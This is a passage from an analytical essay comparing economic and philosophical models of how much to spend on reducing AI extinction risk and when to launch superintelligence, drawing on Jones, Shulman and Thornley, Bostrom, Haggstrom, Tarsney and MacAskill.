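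The value of permanently halving the new danger rises with the size of that danger until it is slightly larger than the hazard from other causes. The value then falls, because half of a very large danger is still enough to make the future short. Growiec and Prettner's exception is therefore too generous to partial measures, which can work as promised and still be worth less to people who think the danger is severe than to people who think it is moderate.

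The paradox may also have little effect on how people behave. Growiec and Prettner report that economic models typically use discount rates of around 5% a year, and that experiments find an average of 33%. At 5%, a benefit ten years away is worth 60.7% as much as the same benefit today. Adding an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year lowers this to 60.0% (own calculation). That change is too small to explain why governments spend so little on preventing extinction.

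## Counting only people alive today

Governments could justify spending far more on preventing extinction even if they counted only people alive today, because a catastrophe that ended humanity would kill all of them. But counting only these people can also justify launching a dangerous AI within a few years. The recommendation depends on whether the planner is deciding how much to spend on safety or when to launch.

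### How lifespans set the horizon

On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose count. Extinction would prevent all later births, so in decisions about extinction, almost no one counts except the people alive today. The view need not be selfish, since a planner can hold it and care equally about all eight billion of them.

The planner's horizon then depends on how long these people live. With no births to offset the deaths, the effective discount rate is pure time preference plus the death rate. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, people have 40 years left on average. Even without pure time preference or an explicit cut-off date, year 100 then has a weight of 8% and year 200 less than 1% (own calculations).

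This horizon lengthens when people live longer, unlike a fixed calendar date. If AI reduced the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year, year 100 would have a weight of 93% and year 1,000 a weight of 49% (own calculations). The same planner would then look more than a thousand years ahead, rather than the few decades they would consider without AI.

### What a lifetime is worth in safety spending

In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much people should pay to make it less dangerous. He starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

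In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a period of T years, with T set at ten in the main case. At the end of the period, a single catastrophe kills everyone with probability δ, which is lower if they have spent more on safety. If they survive, they enjoy the rest of their lives, which are worth V. They maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V

where x is safety spending and β discounts the later years. At the best level of spending, another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the extra chance of survival it could buy. Jones rearranges this condition into

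s/(1−s) = η · δ · [βV / (u′(c) · c)]

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The term in square brackets is the value of people's remaining lives, measured in years of consumption. If a life is valued at the usual $10 million and consumption is about $56,000 a year, an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. If the risk is 1% and η is only 0.01, the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so people should spend almost 2% of GDP on safety.

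That calculation uses what Jones considers cautious round numbers. His main case assumes that spending can cut a 1% risk by at most half, and that spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that cut. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the danger arrives, which, with discounting, reduces the value of the remaining life to about 120 years of consumption. Removing half a percentage point of risk is then worth 0.6 years of GDP. By his approximation, the first dollar of safety spending yields about three dollars of benefit. The return falls as spending rises, and the best level is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

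The best level of spending varies a lot with the assumptions. It is 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including an initial risk between zero and 2%. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In 33.1% of them, the best level was zero, and among the rest it averaged about 12% (own calculation). Spending nothing is best in the main case if the initial risk is only 0.1%, for example, because the first dollar would yield only about 30 cents' worth of benefit.

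The period T is the time until the danger arrives, which Jones varies from 5 to 20 years. It is not the evaluation horizon, since the model counts welfare over people's remaining lives. A later danger lowers the best yearly spending, from 16.9% of GDP when T is 5 years to 10.2% when it is 20, because people have longer to prepare and fewer years of life left to protect. Total spending over the period still rises, from 0.8 to 2 years' worth of GDP (own calculation).

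Lashkari, who discussed the paper at a conference, doubts the comparison with Covid-19. The pandemic's costs were well defined and its link to individual deaths was clear, but it is less clear what investing to reduce existential risk from AI would involve. Many proposed safety measures would also affect how fast AI develops, so people may not be able to choose safety spending independently of that speed. Climate change is perhaps a better comparison, and the United States spends only 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on it.

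Lashkari also asks whether a planner who doesn't know the probabilities should prepare for the worst. If only the size of the risk is uncertain, preparing for the worst means spending more. With an initial risk of 2%, the top of Jones's range, the best level is 23.2% of GDP. But if the planner also doesn't know whether safety spending works, the worst case is that it achieves nothing, so preparing for the worst means spending nothing.

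### Adding future generations

Jones then adds one future generation the size of the present one. He values each of its members at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, because they would have their whole lives ahead of them. The best level of spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. His formulas also give the results for more generations (the last three rows are own calculations):

| Future generations counted | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Remaining extinction risk |
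|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 1 | 29.5% | 0.56% |
| 10 | 49% | 0.52% |
| 100 | 68% | 0.50% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.50% |

A longer horizon always raises spending in this model, but each extra generation has less effect than the one before. The risk can't fall below 0.5%, and people give up more and more consumption to remove the little that remains above that level. With a thousand future generations, people today would live on a sixth of their income for a decade, but the chance of extinction would be only 0.17 percentage points lower than if they had cared only about themselves.

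### A case that voters could accept

Sacrifices of that size are one reason Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, advise against basing government policy on the value of future generations. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments do.

They begin with Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Spread evenly, that is 1.85% a decade. Since 5 billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in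 a car accident.

They then consider a ten-year programme of measures against all three dangers, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. The calculation has four steps:

- The programme reduces the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and so each American's risk of death by 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million people, that saves an expected 181,500 American lives.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
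- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits to them alone are worth $517 billion. The programme passes the test even though these assumptions are deliberately harsh. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits over five times the costs. If they also use the department's main value of $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

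The least certain number is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining a huge set of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell. They find it plausible that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. Nobody has measured this, and if only living Americans count, the programme would fail the cost-benefit test if it reduced the risk by less than 0.077 percentage points (own calculation). The case for AI safety in particular is also indirect, because at most $10 billion of the money goes to AI and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics.

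The programme costs about 0.14% of US GDP a year, around a hundredth of what Jones recommends in his main case (own calculation). The two results are compatible because Shulman and Thornley test one list of measures, while Jones looks for the point at which spending another dollar stops being worthwhile. His answer depends on safety spending remaining effective at trillions of dollars a year, a level nobody has tried.

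#### Why not count future generations?

Shulman and Thornley have two objections to basing policy on future generations. Many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if those generations never existed. The premise would also justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk. A government that accepted it might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It might pay for this by cutting pensions and medical care, and voters would not keep such a government in office.

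A government could take the more moderate view that extinction is especially bad but doesn't justify unlimited sacrifice. That view avoids the absurd policies but gives no rule for deciding which measures are too expensive. Cost-benefit analysis provides one, and US agencies already use it.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that a policy that counts only living people would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that counts all future generations. The best measures would be justified under either policy, and each additional measure achieves less. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of destroying civilization, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance would remove half a percentage point. An early-warning system that halves the second would remove only another quarter of a point, because the first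 measure has already halved the total risk.

Jones's model only partly supports this. Spending for the benefit of living people removes two-thirds of the risk that money can remove. The remaining third is only 0.17 percentage points, but that is still a significant risk to someone who thinks thousands of future generations could be lost.

Some measures, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilization, would do little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund these according to how much citizens are willing to pay out of concern for others. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Future generations would then count as much as living people want them to, which could change with public debate. In a survey they cite, 23% of people considered extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe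 that kills nearly everyone. That share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to think about the long-term consequences.

### The break-even risk for a longer life

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also counts only existing people, but he asks whether and when to launch an AI far more capable than humans. He compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will die within decades without a medical breakthrough, and superintelligence might provide one.

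His simplest model is a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly the gap between global life expectancy and the median age. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability p, it increases life expectancy when

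(1 − p) · 1,400 > 40, or p < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97%

This is the risk cutoff from Jones's models, measured in years of life instead of welfare. Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97% risk. At that risk, launching gives people an expected 42 more years of life, compared with 40 if they never launch, but there is a 97% chance that everyone dies at once.

The threshold depends mostly on how long people would live after AI. If they would live another 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It also depends on whether years in the distant future count. If only the next century counts, the threshold in the 1,400-year case is 62% (own calculation).

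Bostrom then considers two reasons to give distant years less weight. People may simply care less about later years, which he represents with a pure time preference of 3% a year in his middle case. They may also get less from an extra decade if they already expect to live for centuries. He points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately. To represent this, he raises the discounted total of life-years to a power of 0.74, based on studies in health economics. Applied to the choice between launching now and never, his formulas give these thresholds (own calculations, except for the first row):

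| How life-years count | 1,400 years after AI | 60 years after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Every year equally | 97% | 33% |
| Diminishing returns to life-years | 93% | 26% |
| Discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 15% |
| Both | 35% | 11% |

When people could live for 1,400 years, discounting has a far greater effect than diminishing returns because discounting makes the later centuries nearly worthless. Diminishing returns with a power of 0.74 barely reduce the value of extremely long lives, and someone with these preferences would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years (own calculation). Studies of how people value ordinary lifespans are weak evidence about how they would value living for a thousand years.

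On a stronger version of diminishing returns, a full life lasts about 70 years and more time adds little. Bostrom thinks this intuition comes from the illness and loneliness that often accompany old age now. Even under those conditions, many old people want to go on living. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two-thirds were willing to give up at most a month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

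A better life after AI would raise the thresholds again. If each year after AI were twice as good as a year now, the 33% threshold would rise to 67% and the 44% threshold to 72% (own calculations).

### The option to wait

A planner who can wait has a better alternative than never launching. Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk by a fixed percentage each year. If people wait another year, about 2.5% of them die before they can benefit. In return, everyone else faces a smaller risk at launch. With no discounting, waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk falls to

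p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

where m₀ is the death rate before the launch, m₁ the death rate afterwards, and k the rate at which the risk declines. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, k is 0.105, and p* is 0.0243/0.130, or about 19% (own calculation).

The option to wait therefore changes the advice far more than any adjustment for diminishing returns. Suppose the risk is 97% today and falls by 10% a year. People can expect 42 more years of life if they launch immediately, but 783 if they wait almost 16 years, until the risk is 19% (own calculations). At 97%, launching now is no better than never launching, but the planner would rarely have to choose between those two.

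For an AI with an initial risk of 50%, Bostrom's formulas give the following results if safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year (own calculations):

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% discounting | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 3% discounting, life after AI twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| The same, with diminishing returns to life-years | 8.4 years | 21% |

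Discounting lengthens the wait in the second row because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries of life, which are far off, while the risk of dying at launch comes soon. If life after AI would be much better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

The best launch date also depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. If research removes only 1% of the remaining risk a year, an AI with a 50% initial risk should be launched immediately, because people would die faster than the research could help them. If it removes 50% a year, the best wait is 3.9 years and the risk at launch is 3.4% (own calculations). Bostrom finds that long waits are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety research is fairly slow but not hopeless.

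In his more detailed models, safety research progresses fastest just after developers have built a system they can study directly. The best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. If developers can also test the system, they should base the length of the pause on the results.

Bostrom warns that a real pause could go wrong in ways his models leave out. It could come too early, push development into secret military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. Computer hardware could also keep improving during the pause, making progress afterward sudden and more dangerous. For these reasons, he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

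### Why the same people get different advice

On a person-affecting view, the loss from extinction is the rest of each person's normal life, about 40 years. Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, finds this loss enormous compared with a decade of somewhat lower consumption, so people should pay a great deal to avoid extinction. Bostrom instead compares it with a chance of living another 1,400 years. The loss is then small, and people should accept a considerable risk of extinction for that chance.

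The prospect of longer lives strengthens both conclusions, because people would lose more if AI killed them before they could benefit. In Jones's spending model, if successful AI multiplied the value of people's remaining lives by ten, the best level of safety spending would rise from 15.8% of GDP to about 40% (own calculation).

A planner could follow both pieces of advice, because heavy spending on safety could be the best way to launch early. In Bostrom's model, safety improves only with time, and spending cannot speed this up. If the initial risk were 50% and spending could raise the yearly reduction in risk from 10% to 50%, the best launch date would come 5.5 years sooner, and life expectancy would rise from about 910 to 1,231 years (own calculations).

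Counting only living people affects the advice on timing most. Bostrom tolerates little delay because 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. For a planner who also counts future generations, these deaths are still bad, but a year's delay takes only a tiny fraction of a long future. If this planner gives equal weight to every year of a civilization that could last 1,000 years, and even treats the years before the launch as worthless, an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year would justify waiting about 37 years and launching at a risk of 1%. Counting only living people, the planner would wait 9.4 years and launch at 19% (own calculation). Bostrom cites his earlier work, which found that even very long delays could be worthwhile from an impersonal point of view if they reduced existential risk.

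Counting future generations would have much less effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. If every later generation would live 73 years without AI and 1,400 years with it, the risk threshold would still be about 95% (own calculation), because the benefit would recur in every generation, as in Jones's 2024 results for longer lives. The main reason to refuse a high risk for the sake of future people is that they could get the same benefit from a safer AI launched later.

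### Objections to leaving out the future

Most people care about more than the length and quality of existing lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom's main complaint about Bostrom's paper is that it leaves this out. He suspects that most ordinary people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He gives no survey evidence for this, but Bostrom's estimates come from choices about health rather than the end of the world.

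Bostrom considers that people care about others, but he expects these concerns roughly to cancel out. An old woman might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might prefer an earlier one for hers. Haggstrom replies that this argument covers only people alive now and ignores anyone who cares about later generations.

Even a little concern for future generations would change the timing. If people alive today would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make the future safer, they could wait about 20 years instead of 9.4, assuming an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year. The risk at launch would then be 6% instead of 19% (own calculation). The launch date that is best for living people is therefore a weak recommendation, since a modest sacrifice on their part would cut the risk of extinction by about two-thirds.

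Bostrom has told critics that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more plausible moral outlook and thinks the implications of each part are worth working out. He also argues that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. That is probably true of most public spending, but it doesn't show that governments are indifferent to extinction, as a person-affecting planner would be once everyone alive had enjoyed a full life.

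Haggstrom thinks Bostrom's disclaimers let Bostrom make a case for speed while disowning it when challenged, and he worries that policymakers will take the conclusions literally. Bostrom does state the restriction to existing people in the paper's subtitle and again before the first model. But his comparison with surgery can mislead readers who forget that restriction, since a failed operation, unlike human extinction, doesn't prevent future generations from being born.

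There is a further problem even if only living people count. Bostrom notes that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. An AI certain to kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years would therefore score the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would call launching the first AI mass murder. Bostrom has answered that his simplest model was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that the later models add some of the missing considerations. But the same substitution works in those models, where launching at a 19% risk would be equivalent to a plan certain to kill about 1.5 billion people (own calculation). The two are equivalent because the models add up life-years without regard to who gets them or who agreed to the plan.

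The models also include little about other ways to extend life. Bostrom acknowledges that if effective anti-aging treatments were coming anyway, it could make sense to wait much longer. If these treatments cut the death rate before launch to a tenth of its present level, the best wait in the 50% example would rise from 9.4 to 32 years (own calculation). The effect is smaller in his own results, which include discounting and assume that most safety progress comes early. But he doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are, so his main results apply to a world in which superintelligence is the only realistic chance of a much longer life.

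Living people also have different interests in when superintelligence is launched. If safety research removes 10% of the risk each year, someone with ten years left to live should prefer to launch once the risk is below 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13% (own calculations). Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have the least to lose and the least time to wait. Haggstrom wants to respect people's preferences by asking them, and thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

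## What a surviving civilization is taken to be worth

A planner who counts future generations has to estimate how much future life there would be. In his paper on safety spending, Jones added only one generation. Other authors have tried to count all future generations, and their totals range from about 10^16 to 10^54 years of human life.

Most of these estimates multiply four inputs. Let L be the number of years civilization can expect to last if it survives the present danger, and N the average number of people alive at a time. Q is the value of a year of life compared with a year today, and Δ is the lasting change that a choice makes to the chance of survival. The expected benefit of the choice, in years of life at today's quality, is

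Δ × L × N × Q

The continuation value is the product of L, N and Q. L and N cancel out if AI raises welfare by the same proportion in every future year, but they matter when AI's benefit is temporary or when people today make a sacrifice to protect everyone who comes later.

### How long and how many

Some of the early estimates were made to work out how much to spend on stopping asteroids. In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner valued the human race at $2 million a life, according to Insurance Journal (2017). At that price, today's 8 billion people are worth $16 quadrillion. The same article cites a British task force's estimate that an asteroid large enough to kill at least 1.5 billion people has a 1 in 250,000 chance of hitting the Earth each year. That is an expected 6,000 deaths a year, which would justify spending up to $12 billion a year on prevention without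 counting any future generations (own calculations).

Counting future generations greatly raises the dollar value placed on survival. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) describes a calculation that the journalist Bryan Walsh made with numbers from a Global Challenges Foundation report. If humanity lasts another 50 million years, 3 quadrillion people will be born. If each life is valued at only $50,000, extinction would cost $150 quintillion, and it would make sense to spend up to $750 trillion a year to prevent an asteroid strike. RealClearScience calls this preposterous because it is more than nine times the size of the world economy.

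The length of the future only partly explains that result. The calculation implies a 1 in 200,000 chance of extinction by asteroid each year, which is slightly higher than the task force's figure for an asteroid that might leave most people alive. If the yearly chance of an asteroid that kills everyone is 1 in 100 million, the justified spending falls to $1.5 trillion (own calculations), which is still far more than any government would pay.

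In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Jason Matheny supposed that a $20 billion defence system could halve a one-in-a-million chance of extinction by asteroid over a century. He assumed that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* existed, with a population of 10 billion. The system would then save an expected 8 billion life-years, at $2.50 each. If humanity would otherwise last only 1,000 years, the cost per life-year rises to $4,000. If only life-years in the next century count, it is $40,000 (own calculation).

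*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live beyond Earth in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. The supercluster contains about 10^13 stars, so if an average star could support 10^10 biological humans, 10^23 people could be alive at once. A civilization could also use the energy of stars to run human minds on computers. One star could power 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a brain takes about 10^17, so the supercluster could support 10^38 minds. Compared with a population of 10 billion on Earth, settling space would multiply the number of people by 10^13 if they are biological and by 10^28 if they are digital.

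On the more cautious of these estimates, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than 10^13 potential lives. Bostrom nevertheless concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would waste only about 1% of the total. A utilitarian should accept a delay of that length to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

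This exchange rate depends on giving distant years almost full weight. Bostrom writes that his conclusion would hold with some discounting, but the rate would have to be very low. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, a one-percentage-point gain in the probability of survival is worth a delay of only about ten years, if survival is otherwise nearly certain. At 1% a year, 10^38 people living 10,000 years from now count for less than one person today (own calculations).

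In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated how much life the future could hold. If Earth supported a billion people at a time for a billion years, they would live 10^18 years in total, or the 10^16 lives in the calculation that Thorstad criticized. Biological humans spread through space could have 10^34 years of life, and digital minds 10^54, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length. Even if the digital estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, he wrote, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

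A reader tried to reproduce that figure in a forum thread, *help me understand this expected value calculation*, by multiplying 10^50 expected lives by a risk reduction of 10^-20. The answer is 10^30 lives, but Bostrom's wording amounts to 10^20 (own calculation), so he understated his own result by a factor of ten billion. The mistake doesn't affect his argument, because either number is far larger than any benefit a government could otherwise achieve.

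These totals would reduce the tolerable risk of AI to almost nothing in Jones's model. With γ = 2 and no discounting, an instant singularity is worth about seven years of life to each person, or 57 billion years for 8 billion people. Dividing this benefit by the size of the future gives the largest extinction risk worth taking (own calculations):

| Future at stake | Years of life | Largest risk worth taking |
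|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people on Earth for 1.6 million years | 1.6 × 10^16 | 1 in 280,000 |
| 3 quadrillion lives of 100 years, over 50 million years | 3 × 10^17 | 1 in 5 million |
| 1 billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10^18 | 1 in 18 million |
| Biological humans in space | 10^34 | 6 × 10^-24 |
| Digital minds in space | 10^54 | 6 × 10^-44 |

The table assumes that humanity would reach the same future without AI. If AI makes space settlement more likely, the size of the future largely cancels out again. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of settling space without AI and a 60% chance with it. The planner should then accept an extinction risk of up to 17%, whether the future in space contains 10^34 years of life or 10^54 (own calculation).

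### Value that grows while the effect fades

Multiplying averages hides the order in which things happen. Settling a galaxy takes a long time, and the longer it takes, the more chances there are for some other event to undo what people achieve today. The philosopher Tarsney models both processes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. He defines longtermism as the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on the effects on the far future.

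He compares two ways to spend $1 million. A public health programme in poor countries would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on preventing extinction would slightly raise the chance that a civilization exists 1,000 years from now. The model counts benefits only from that date onward.

After that, the difference lasts until a nullifying event happens. One kind is a later catastrophe that would have destroyed civilization anyway. The other is the arrival of a replacement, such as a new intelligent species on Earth or settlers from elsewhere, which would fill the gap if humanity had died out. If nullifying events happen at a yearly rate r, the chance that the difference still exists after t years is e^(−rt). The expected value of the spending is

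p × ∫ [v_E + v_S · n(t)] · e^(−rt) dt

where p is the change in the chance of survival, v_E the yearly value of life on Earth, v_S the yearly value of life around each settled star, and n(t) the number of stars settled by year t. Settlement spreads in all directions at a constant speed, so the settled volume grows with the cube of time.

Tarsney picks deliberately cautious numbers for most of these inputs. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for 1,000 years, the chance of surviving would rise by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10^-14. He also assumes that Earth keeps producing 6 billion years of healthy life a year, that each settled star supports 300 million people, and that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light. He also runs a version without space settlement that ends after 500 million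 years, when the Sun may have made Earth uninhabitable.

He does not try to estimate r, and reports results for a wide range of rates. The benefits below are multiples of what the health programme achieves:

| Nullifying events | With space settlement | On Earth only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
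| 1 in 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in a million years | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 1 in 100 million years | 450 billion | 1.2 |

If civilization settles space, preventing extinction is the better use of the money when r is below 0.000135, or about one event every 7,400 years. If it stays on Earth, r has to be below 0.000000012, or about one event every 83 million years. Tarsney considers this second threshold extremely demanding, because another intelligent species might well evolve sooner than that.

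The two columns differ so much because an expanding civilization's population grows with the cube of time. On Earth, a tenfold fall in r makes the future ten times longer and therefore ten times more valuable. In an expanding civilization, the later years also contain far more people, so the same fall can multiply the value by 10,000.

An evaluation horizon can reverse the result whatever the rate is. Even if no nullifying event could happen, a planner with these inputs would prefer the health programme unless the horizon were at least 17,500 years away. If humanity stayed on Earth, the horizon would have to be about 83 million years away (own calculations). Both figures are far longer than any horizon economists use.

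These thresholds are sensitive to p, the least certain input after r. Tarsney calculates that if $1 million reduced the risk by one in ten billion and the solar system eventually held 100 times as much value as the Earth does now, preventing extinction would be the better choice even without space settlement, as long as r was below 0.6% a year. To estimate p cautiously, he also assumes that humanity's effort is spread evenly over 1,000 years, although money spent before a danger arrives should do more good than money spent afterwards.

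The possibility that another civilization would replace humanity affects p and r in every estimate of this kind. In a supplement to a series of essays on the long-term future, William MacAskill and Philip Trammell think it more likely than not that another species on Earth would develop civilization if only humans died out. They also estimate about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. If both chances were 50% and independent, and any replacement were as good as humanity, extinction would destroy only a quarter of the value that the simple product suggests (own calculation). This discount may not apply to an AI that killed everyone and then spread through space, because it could also displace the replacements.

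### How good the future would be

In that series, MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that survival might secure only a small part of what humanity could achieve. The research organization Forethought published the essays, two of which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse. They approximate the expected value of the future as

Surviving × Flourishing

Surviving is the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if it does, as a share of the value of the best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. MacAskill uses 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which he describes as close to his own views.

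On these numbers, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Ensuring that survivors reach the best feasible future would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

The low estimate for Flourishing comes from the idea that a future can go wrong in many ways that its inhabitants wouldn't notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a world of a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace on a restored Earth. On some moral views, that world loses nearly all its potential value by staying small. Another prosperous society might own digital minds, or fill the galaxy with blissful beings who have no friendships and learn nothing. Whichever moral view is correct, people could easily act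 on a different one.

In one illustrative model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Because the factors are multiplied, one serious failure is enough to spoil an otherwise excellent future. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only 0.03, and a future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of 0.48.

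The model shows how Flourishing could be low, but the number it produces depends on untested assumptions. If each factor fell between 0.5 and 1, the average product would be 0.24 (own calculation). The average would also be higher if the factors tended to rise together, because a society that decides wisely in one area also does so in others.

Jones's model implies nearly the opposite of MacAskill and Moorhouse's view of quality. With γ = 2, people today are already close to the ceiling on utility, so survival secures almost all the utility a person can have. The difference arises partly because Jones limits each person's welfare but not the size of the population. It also arises because only consumption improves lives in his model, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse leave room for goods that nobody has thought of yet.

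If they are right, AI's effect on the quality of the future could matter more than its effect on growth. An AI that raised Flourishing from 10% to 20% would double the value of survival and justify an extinction risk of up to 50%. One that lowered it to 5% would not be worth adopting even if it carried no extinction risk (own calculations).

#### Can anyone improve it?

MacAskill regards the difficulty of improving the future as the strongest argument against his view, so he claims only that Flourishing deserves a priority similar to survival. Tarsney gives a reason to expect this difficulty. Later generations can undo a reform of institutions or values, or make the same reform themselves, so r is probably higher for such improvements than for preventing extinction.

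The reply in the essays is that advanced AI could make some choices permanent. A government could build an AI to enforce a constitution, keep copies of it in several places, and use the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. Leaders might live indefinitely, or design their successors to agree with them. MacAskill thinks such technology could settle within decades how the future goes. If so, r could also become very low for improvements and for mistakes.

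#### Which worlds survive because of safety work

The supplement also argues for valuing survival less because a world that needs saving is probably badly run, so its future is likely to be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and an extinction risk of 2%, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a risk of 38%. The averages are the familiar 10% and 20%. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run. The expected value of the future they save is then 1.9% of the best feasible one, about a fifth of the 10% average.

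The effect could be the opposite for AI. If computers can do far more with a given amount of processing power than people now realize, dangerous AI could arrive sooner, but the best possible future would also be more valuable. MacAskill and Trammell mention this possibility and think the argument about badly run worlds is probably stronger, though they accept that this is debatable.

The forum post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* takes a related objection much further. It estimates the expected future at 1.4 × 10^52 lives and notes that surviving one more year adds almost nothing to that total. The comparison is misleading, because extinction this year would also take away every later year. The post's better argument is that safety work may barely change the chance of the most valuable futures. If those futures occur only in worlds that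 were never in much danger, preventing a catastrophe in other worlds does little to make them more likely.

### Could survival be bad?

All the calculations so far treat the continuation value as positive. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption because people usually think lives today are worth living, and a civilization able to settle a supercluster could surely give its members at least minimally good lives.

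A civilization that can provide good lives may not do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that factory farming makes tens of billions of animals miserable every year, and that this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human welfare. A future civilization could treat digital minds the same way on a far larger scale. Under the argument about badly run worlds, MacAskill and Trammell think that, on some moral views, the futures people save by preventing extinction could even be worse than nothing, even though the future as a whole is good.

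MacAskill nevertheless expects that people will miss opportunities to create good things more often than they will create bad ones. He estimates that suffering should count for about 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. At a weight of 4, the future is good overall if suffering makes up less than 20% of all experience, and at a weight of 10, if it makes up less than 9% (own calculation). He does not estimate what the share will be.

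Another reply is that survivors can still correct a bad future, but extinction is irreversible. That is a good reason to prefer survival when the value of the future is uncertain. This reason is weaker if the first people to control powerful AI can make their values permanent, because later generations might then be unable to correct anything.

In a cost-benefit model that scores extinction as zero, a planner who assigned even a slightly negative continuation value to civilization would treat a higher extinction risk as a benefit. A small error in the estimated balance of happiness and suffering would therefore reverse the model's advice, and assuming a longer or more populous future would strengthen the case for the wrong choice.

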